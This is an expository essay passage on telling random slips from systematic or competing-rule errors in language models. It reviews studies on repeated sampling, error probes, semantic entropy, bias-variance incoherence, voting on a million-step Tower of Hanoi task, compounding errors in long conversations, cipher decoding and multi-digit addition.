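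Researchers have since collected more answers from each person. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) addresses how to estimate how much of the time one person holds each set of preferences. *Dominance and transitivity* reports a study in which 22 people answered each question 60 times. Most had transitive preferences, but seven showed signs of circular preferences on at least one set of gambles, six of them at least part of the time. A language model is easier to study this way because a new conversation has no memory of the previous answer.

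Repeated trials cannot separate every pair of explanations. Birnbaum shows that a model in which a person has one true pattern of preferences and makes independent errors can make exactly the same predictions as a model in which the person draws a pattern from a mixture at every choice and never makes an error. Birnbaum later stressed that the model with a single true pattern is only a special case, and that answers stop being independent once true preferences vary. In arithmetic, a system that chooses afresh between plus and quus at every sum, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, produces the same pattern of right and wrong answers as our random-slip system. We could tell the two apart only by what the wrong answers are and where they occur.

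### Noisy patterns and description length

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett doubts that there is always a fact about which description is right. He printed rows of dots that alternate between ten black and ten white, then had a computer change some of them at random. Listing all 900 dots in a picture takes 900 bits, one per dot. If few dots were changed, stating the pattern and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list.

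By this standard, the same data can contain several real patterns. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a lot of noise, while Brown finds some order in that noise and uses a more complicated pattern with only 5 percent noise. Both can make money by betting on the next dot if they allow for their own error rates. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones can answer that it is easier to use and just as profitable.

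Description length often does give a reason to prefer one pattern. Suppose Jones's pattern leaves 25 percent noise. With an efficient code, the exceptions among 900 dots take about 730 bits for Jones and 258 for Brown. Brown's total description is therefore shorter unless the more complicated pattern takes at least 472 extra bits to state. With ten times as many dots, Brown would save about 4,720 bits on exceptions, while the pattern would take no more bits to state. Jones's pattern may still be better to use when time is short, but that advantage is separate from description length.

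The method also separates our three systems. Suppose each answers the same 100 sums in 100 conversations, and we want to record which of the 10,000 answers are wrong. This takes about 0.47 bits per answer, or 4,690 bits, for the random-slip system. We need to list only the sums it gets wrong for the fixed-error system, and only the quus conversations for the switching system. Either list takes about 47 bits, plus a short statement of the pattern. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's *Brainchildren* points out that the task changes if we want to reproduce the statistics rather than the particular data. Randomness then has a short description, because we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. All three systems then have short descriptions, and we have to compare how well each description predicts the joint distribution.

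Comparing the lengths of records can still end in a tie. Suppose a system answers 125 half the time and 5 half the time, with a fresh draw for each answer. Any given series of answers has the same probability under "addition, with slips into quus half the time" as under "quus, with slips into addition half the time", so neither description leads to a shorter record. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which outputs are errors, because they think it is running different programs. He thinks there is no fact about which program it is really running.

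If a function differs from addition only on sums nobody has asked about, which of the two has the shorter description depends on the language used. Addition is shorter to state in English, but a language with a single word for the other function would reverse this. Such a language would be odd, and explaining why its oddness matters brings back the dispute over Lewis's appeal to naturalness.

Even when description length gives a clear answer, it may not be the one we want. Take again the system whose only error on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 is to answer 115 to 68 + 57. We can call this a slip or add an exception to the rule. Stating the exception takes about 13 bits to identify one pair out of 10,000 and about 8 bits to identify one answer out of 199, or 21 bits in total. If slips occur about once in 10,000 answers, recording one slip also takes about 21 bits, so the two descriptions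 are equally long after one wrong answer. If we ask again and get 115 again, recording a second slip takes another 21 bits, while the exception adds nothing to the length. The shorter description is now "add, except that 68 + 57 is 115". It summarizes the system's behavior better, but it makes a persistent mistake part of the rule.

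## What repeated sampling has found about model errors

Researchers who put the same questions to the same models dozens of times have found some errors like those of the random-slip system and others like those of the fixed-error system. Most of these experiments start a fresh conversation for every sample and look at one question at a time, which shows whether a model's wrong answers to that question vary. This is a poor way to detect a system that switches between two rules, because on any single question its errors look like random slips.

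### Asking the same question thirty times

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each of a set of trivia questions at a temperature of 1. They used four small open models, all versions of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, which are now of mainly historical interest. They then sorted the questions by what the 30 answers looked like:

| Type | What the 30 answers contain |
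|---|---|
| Mostly right | The right answer at least 15 times, and some errors |
| Mostly the same error | One particular wrong answer at least 15 times |
| Two competing answers | The right answer and a wrong one at least 5 times each, with counts no more than 5 apart |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers |

This, together with a type for refusals and one for questions the model always gets right, covered 96 percent of one Mistral model's errors.

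Our model would normally count as mostly right on 68 + 57, since we expect about 27 of its 30 answers to be 125. The random-slip and switching systems would also normally count as mostly right on every sum, but the fixed-error system never would.

Two competing answers to a question are not enough to show that a model is mixing two rules. If a model splits its answers to 68 + 57 evenly between 125 and 5, it may be following quus half the time, or it may add normally and have trouble with this one sum. To tell which, we would need its answers to other sums in the same conversations. Checking other answers would not help much with trivia questions, because knowing who wrote one novel doesn't help us work out who wrote another.

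Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict a question's type from the internal activity behind the model's greedy answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions to which the model gives many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying questions on which it mostly repeats one error.

In another experiment, a probe trained to detect errors chose one of the 30 sampled answers to each question. This made little difference to accuracy when the model was mostly right. When the model was mostly wrong, split between two answers or scattered among many, the probe's choice was sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's usual answer. So the model can contain information that favours the right answer even when a wrong one is more probable. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring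 likely text may override those favouring true text.

If they are right, some frequent errors count as slips under the mechanism view, because something interferes with a process that would otherwise find the right answer. The evidence for this is incomplete. The probe was trained on answers that a program had already checked against the correct ones, and a probe trained on one kind of task rarely detected errors in another kind better than the output probabilities did. The experiment also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects when it answers.

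### Errors that a model always repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat across samples. For each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the greedy one.

The low temperature makes this test easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose each answer is a single token, and a wrong answer has a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 1, with only one alternative. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.988, so all 15 samples give it 83 percent of the time. At 1, they would all give it only 21 percent of the time. A self-consistent error is therefore one that seldom varies at a low temperature, though it may still vary sometimes.

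Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Errors that varied became much less common as the models got bigger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Resampling would therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

This matters for a popular way to detect errors called semantic entropy. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread, on the assumption that a wide spread signals an error. Tan and colleagues scored it by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer:

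| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on another model's activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, because errors count as self-consistent only when the samples agree. It can even do worse than chance, since some right answers vary in meaning across samples and so look more suspicious than a repeated mistake. The drop in the probes' scores is more informative, because it suggests that these errors also look more like right answers inside the network.

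Using a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. We might expect more overlap if most of these errors were mistakes that many writers share, like the Finnish "Thaimaaseen", although the Llama model is five times as large and may answer more of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they mention misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training.

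The most probable answer is wrong in all these cases, so whether the model is breaking its rule depends on whether we take the mode view or the practice view. Fifteen identical errors on one question rule out an unlucky draw from a model that usually answers correctly, but they don't help us decide between the two views.

### Bias, variance and mixtures

A statistical method called the bias-variance decomposition gives a more precise way to measure how much a model's errors vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how far its individual answers spread around that average:

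error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake on a given question, and close to 1 if its average answer is nearly right but its individual answers vary.

We can work this out for the three hypothetical systems that each get 90 percent of their sums right, supposing every wrong answer is 5. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic penalty for errors, but they report similar results with squared differences, which are easier to calculate. We make one list that gives each possible answer a 1 if the system prints it and a 0 if not, and another that gives the right answer a 1 and every other answer a 0. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

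| System | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-slip | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Fixed-error | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The switching system gets the same score as the random-slip system, although it follows either plus or quus perfectly in every conversation. A system that followed each function in half of its conversations would have a bias² and a variance of 0.5 each, so half of its error would count as incoherence.

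Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and software repairs, usually with at least 30 samples per question. On every task, errors were more incoherent for questions on which the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably not come from pursuing a stable goal. But a system that switched between two stable goals would also look incoherent by this measure. To detect this, we would have to check whether its errors on different questions in the same conversation were consistent with each other.

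On the science and general knowledge questions, each sample's prompt contained a different random set of worked examples. Some of the measured variance may therefore be a regular response to the examples rather than randomness in sampling the outputs. The varying examples can't explain the whole trend, because it also appeared on the software tasks, whose prompts did not vary in this way.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the trend might only reflect difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but substantially more incoherent, meaning its errors were more scattered. We would expect this if each step of reasoning is another chance to go off in a different direction, and it fits random slips better than a single competing rule. Telling the models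 to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and in most of them it slightly reduced incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They were more incoherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was less clear. The result for easy questions fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the errors that remain as models grow are mostly repeated ones. The result for hard questions suggests the opposite, but Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, while the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering.

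One experiment comes closer to a case where we know the rule. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, so on average they moved towards the right point before they could follow the path reliably. All the training examples came from that one procedure, so it is natural to describe the networks as following one rule with slips.

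Another way to distinguish slips from a mixture is to fit both descriptions to the same answers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) does this for problems with several valid solutions, where a model has to assign a value to each item. One description is a mixture of search procedures. The other is a single procedure that sometimes makes random errors. With probability δ it picks a random item instead of the next one, and with probability ε it gives an item a random value from those still allowed. We can calculate exactly how often this noisy procedure would reach each solution first, then choose the δ and ε that make the models' actual solutions most probable. If a mixture of procedures predicts new solutions better than the best-fitting noisy procedure, that is evidence for the mixture.

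In the same study, three small open models did not choose a solution before they started to reason. The median commitment to the final solution first reached 90 percent between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the written reasoning, depending on the model and the type of problem. The choice seems to form during the reasoning.

### A million steps without an error

If a model's errors are independent and its most probable answer is right, voting across repeated samples should remove nearly all of them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier experiments had found that leading models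 nearly always failed with more than five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling until one answer had at least k more votes than any other.

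Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival. The chance that the right answer wins is:

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The reason is that every series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the rival k ahead. The original series is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image, however long it is. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore p^k to (1 − p)^k.

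With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the right answer wins with probability 0.729 ÷ 0.730, or 0.9986. That would be excellent for a single sum but hopeless for a million moves:

| Accuracy of one vote | Chance that one move is right, k = 3 | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9986 | Almost zero |
| 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.999999999 | 0.999 |

A larger k can make up for a weaker model. With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the chance of a perfect solution is about 98 percent. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

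Voting helps only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has probability p = 0.4 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.6, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time with k = 3 and less than 2 percent of the time with k = 10. Like majority voting, this method therefore can't correct the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found.

With k = 3, the system solved the puzzle without an error. The condition evidently held at every move, and most of the errors behaved as if they were independent. In an earlier check, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. They report an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for short answers. At that rate, if the model always failed on the same moves, about ten would have gone wrong both times.

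In the full run, however, the errors were not perfectly independent. If they had been, and all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong much more often when the analysis included very long or badly formatted answers. The error rate rose to around 10 percent for answers longer than about 700 tokens. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which removed some of the repeated errors.

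A few moves were still unusually difficult for no obvious reason. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. One peg held only disk 13, and another held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Both competing wrong answers were to move disk 13 onto the other stack, as if disk 14 were at the top. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, so in these answers the model mistook the first disk in that stack's list for the top one, although it correctly identified the top disk on the third peg.

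Those wrong votes share a particular misreading, so they don't look like random slips. They counted as different answers only because they described the position after the illegal move differently. If the system had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have counted together, and the right answer might have taken longer to win. The misreading could be a second, smaller regularity that sometimes determines the model's output in this position, but one position isn't enough to show that. We would need to know whether the model also reads lists from the wrong end in similar positions. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt to make samples less likely to share an error, which would also help answer this question.

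### Errors that make further errors more likely

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, each call received only the current position and the previous move, so a confused answer could not affect later ones unless it won the vote. In an ordinary conversation, the model's input contains all its earlier answers, including the wrong ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects later answers in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

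In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model got one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

If a model is 99 percent accurate on every turn, its chance of having made no errors falls to one half after 69 turns. For that chance to reach one half within 15 turns, accuracy would have to be below about 95.5 percent from the start. A constant error rate therefore doesn't fit an almost perfect first turn followed by a fall to one half within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues confirmed that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the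 right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically make later turns wrong.

The model's accuracy fell over successive turns partly because the text grew longer. When Sinha and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with correct ones, its accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than on turn 1. When they put errors into the earlier answers, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as they added more. Larger models were no less prone to this effect of earlier errors.

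The errors in these conversations are neither independent nor exchangeable, since an early error has more chance to cause others. Long correct stretches in some conversations and clusters of errors in others could therefore look as if they came from a switching system when only the slip rate had changed.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict likely text. A text that already has many wrong totals will probably contain more. If so, two regularities affect the model's output: one continues the calculation, and the other continues the text in the same manner. We could test this by making all the inserted totals wrong in the same way, for instance too low by 10. If the model's own totals were then also too low by 10, it would be continuing a pattern, whereas scattered errors would mean that the earlier errors had only made it less reliable.

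Models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, and they could carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of December 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They must therefore either make very few errors per step or correct most of the errors that matter, but completing a task doesn't show which they do.

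### Errors that follow what is common in text

Errors are also evidence of a second regularity when they depend on something that the rule ignores. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". The rule for decoding is to move each letter back by the same number of places, however probable or improbable the message is. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

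The model may combine decoding with a preference for common text in every answer, rather than decoding on some occasions and guessing on others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour the right word over a more common one by 20 to 1, but the more common word appears 100 times as often in text. A model that multiplied these ratios would favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. The same preference for common words would correct many slips in ordinary sentences but introduce errors in unusual messages. A model that switched between decoding and guessing would be a different system, although it might have the same accuracy.

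*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers poorly at most shift sizes when it answered directly. It was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it had some general ability to apply a shift. When it wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on letters depended on how probable the answer was, what it had memorised, and noise in the reasoning. Only the noise fits the usual picture of slips. Each of these influences predicts errors on different messages, so the pattern of errors is stronger evidence for several influences than an overall error rate would be.

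Training a model to reason reduces the effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. Its accuracy also depended on the answer's probability in three other tasks, including reversing a list of words. In all four tasks, it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

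Older models also did much better on common tasks than on rare versions of them, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on both. The difference returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On acronyms, it scored 100 percent on the common version and 99.9 percent on the rare one, but used far more reasoning on the rare one. Almost perfect accuracy can therefore hide a difference in how a model reaches its answers.

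o1-preview is now more than two years old, so these percentages may tell us little about current models. The method still applies to them. If a model's rare errors fall mostly on improbable answers, they are not purely random slips, however few they are.

Tests of grammar in a much smaller model gave similar evidence. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), Manna, Snyder and Tabor trained a version of Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly during training on 67 types of minimal pair, with 1,000 pairs of each type. The model favoured the grammatical sentences both early and late in training for 34 types, and the ungrammatical ones both early and late for 24. For the other nine, it switched from favouring the ungrammatical sentences to favouring the grammatical ones, and no type switched the other way.

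Manna and colleagues think that a model first learns which words often appear next to each other, and that it gets stuck if these pairs favour the wrong sentence. In one of their examples, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, because it leaves out whom Patrick will talk to. In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so the frequency of word pairs favours the ungrammatical sentence.

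They excluded types with unclear differences or poorly matched sentences, which left 14 of the 24 persistent errors. They judged that the frequency of word pairs explained 12 of these. Among the types that the model got right early, it also explained all 30 that they could assess. If this is correct, the model's errors follow a simpler regularity that happens to agree with grammar in many cases and conflicts with it in others, much as quus agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57.

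The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Manna and colleagues made these judgements by hand and had not yet compared the model systematically with one that uses only word pairs. Second, the two sentences about Patrick don't convey the same message. On Hu and colleagues' account, a model that had learned the grammar perfectly might still give the second sentence a higher probability, because people say someone "is about to" do something much more often than they say someone is irritating. So some of these 24 types may reflect an unfair comparison rather than a competing rule.

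### Slips and collapse in longer sums

Addition gives us a clearer standard, which is the same for numbers of any length. If a model adds digit by digit with a small, constant chance of a mistake on each digit, its accuracy should fall gradually as the numbers get longer. Accuracy should instead fall abruptly just beyond the lengths in its training data if the model has learned a method that works only for those lengths.

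The collapse that Barman and colleagues reported was of the abrupt kind. They trained small models on sums of limited length and used greedy decoding, so unlucky draws played no part:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
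| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

A constant slip rate can't explain the result for Lucie, because making a 30-digit number one or two digits longer only slightly raises the chance of a slip. Something changed at the edge of the training data, but it need not be a switch to a second rule for longer sums. The models may have been unable to keep track of digits in positions they had never seen filled. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a better way to line up the columns, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in its training data rose from 0 to 34 percent, although the change gave it no information about how to add or carry. This suggests part of the failure lay in reading the numbers, not in the method of addition.

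The decline was more gradual when larger models were given a written procedure for addition and asked to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 39 percent of 35-digit sums. If its slips were independent and equally likely at every digit, we would expect 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, for the longer sums. The actual figure is moderately lower, and slips becoming somewhat more common in longer texts could account for the difference. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 percent to 0, where the same calculation predicts about 25 percent, so a constant slip rate clearly doesn't fit its results.

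Neither is a leading model in late 2026, and people who need long sums can give a model a calculator. But the written steps contain errors that can't be seen in the final answers. At five digits, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, yet it carried out the supplied procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. The other 66 totals are correct by the rule for addition, but the recorded steps break the procedure that the model was told to follow.
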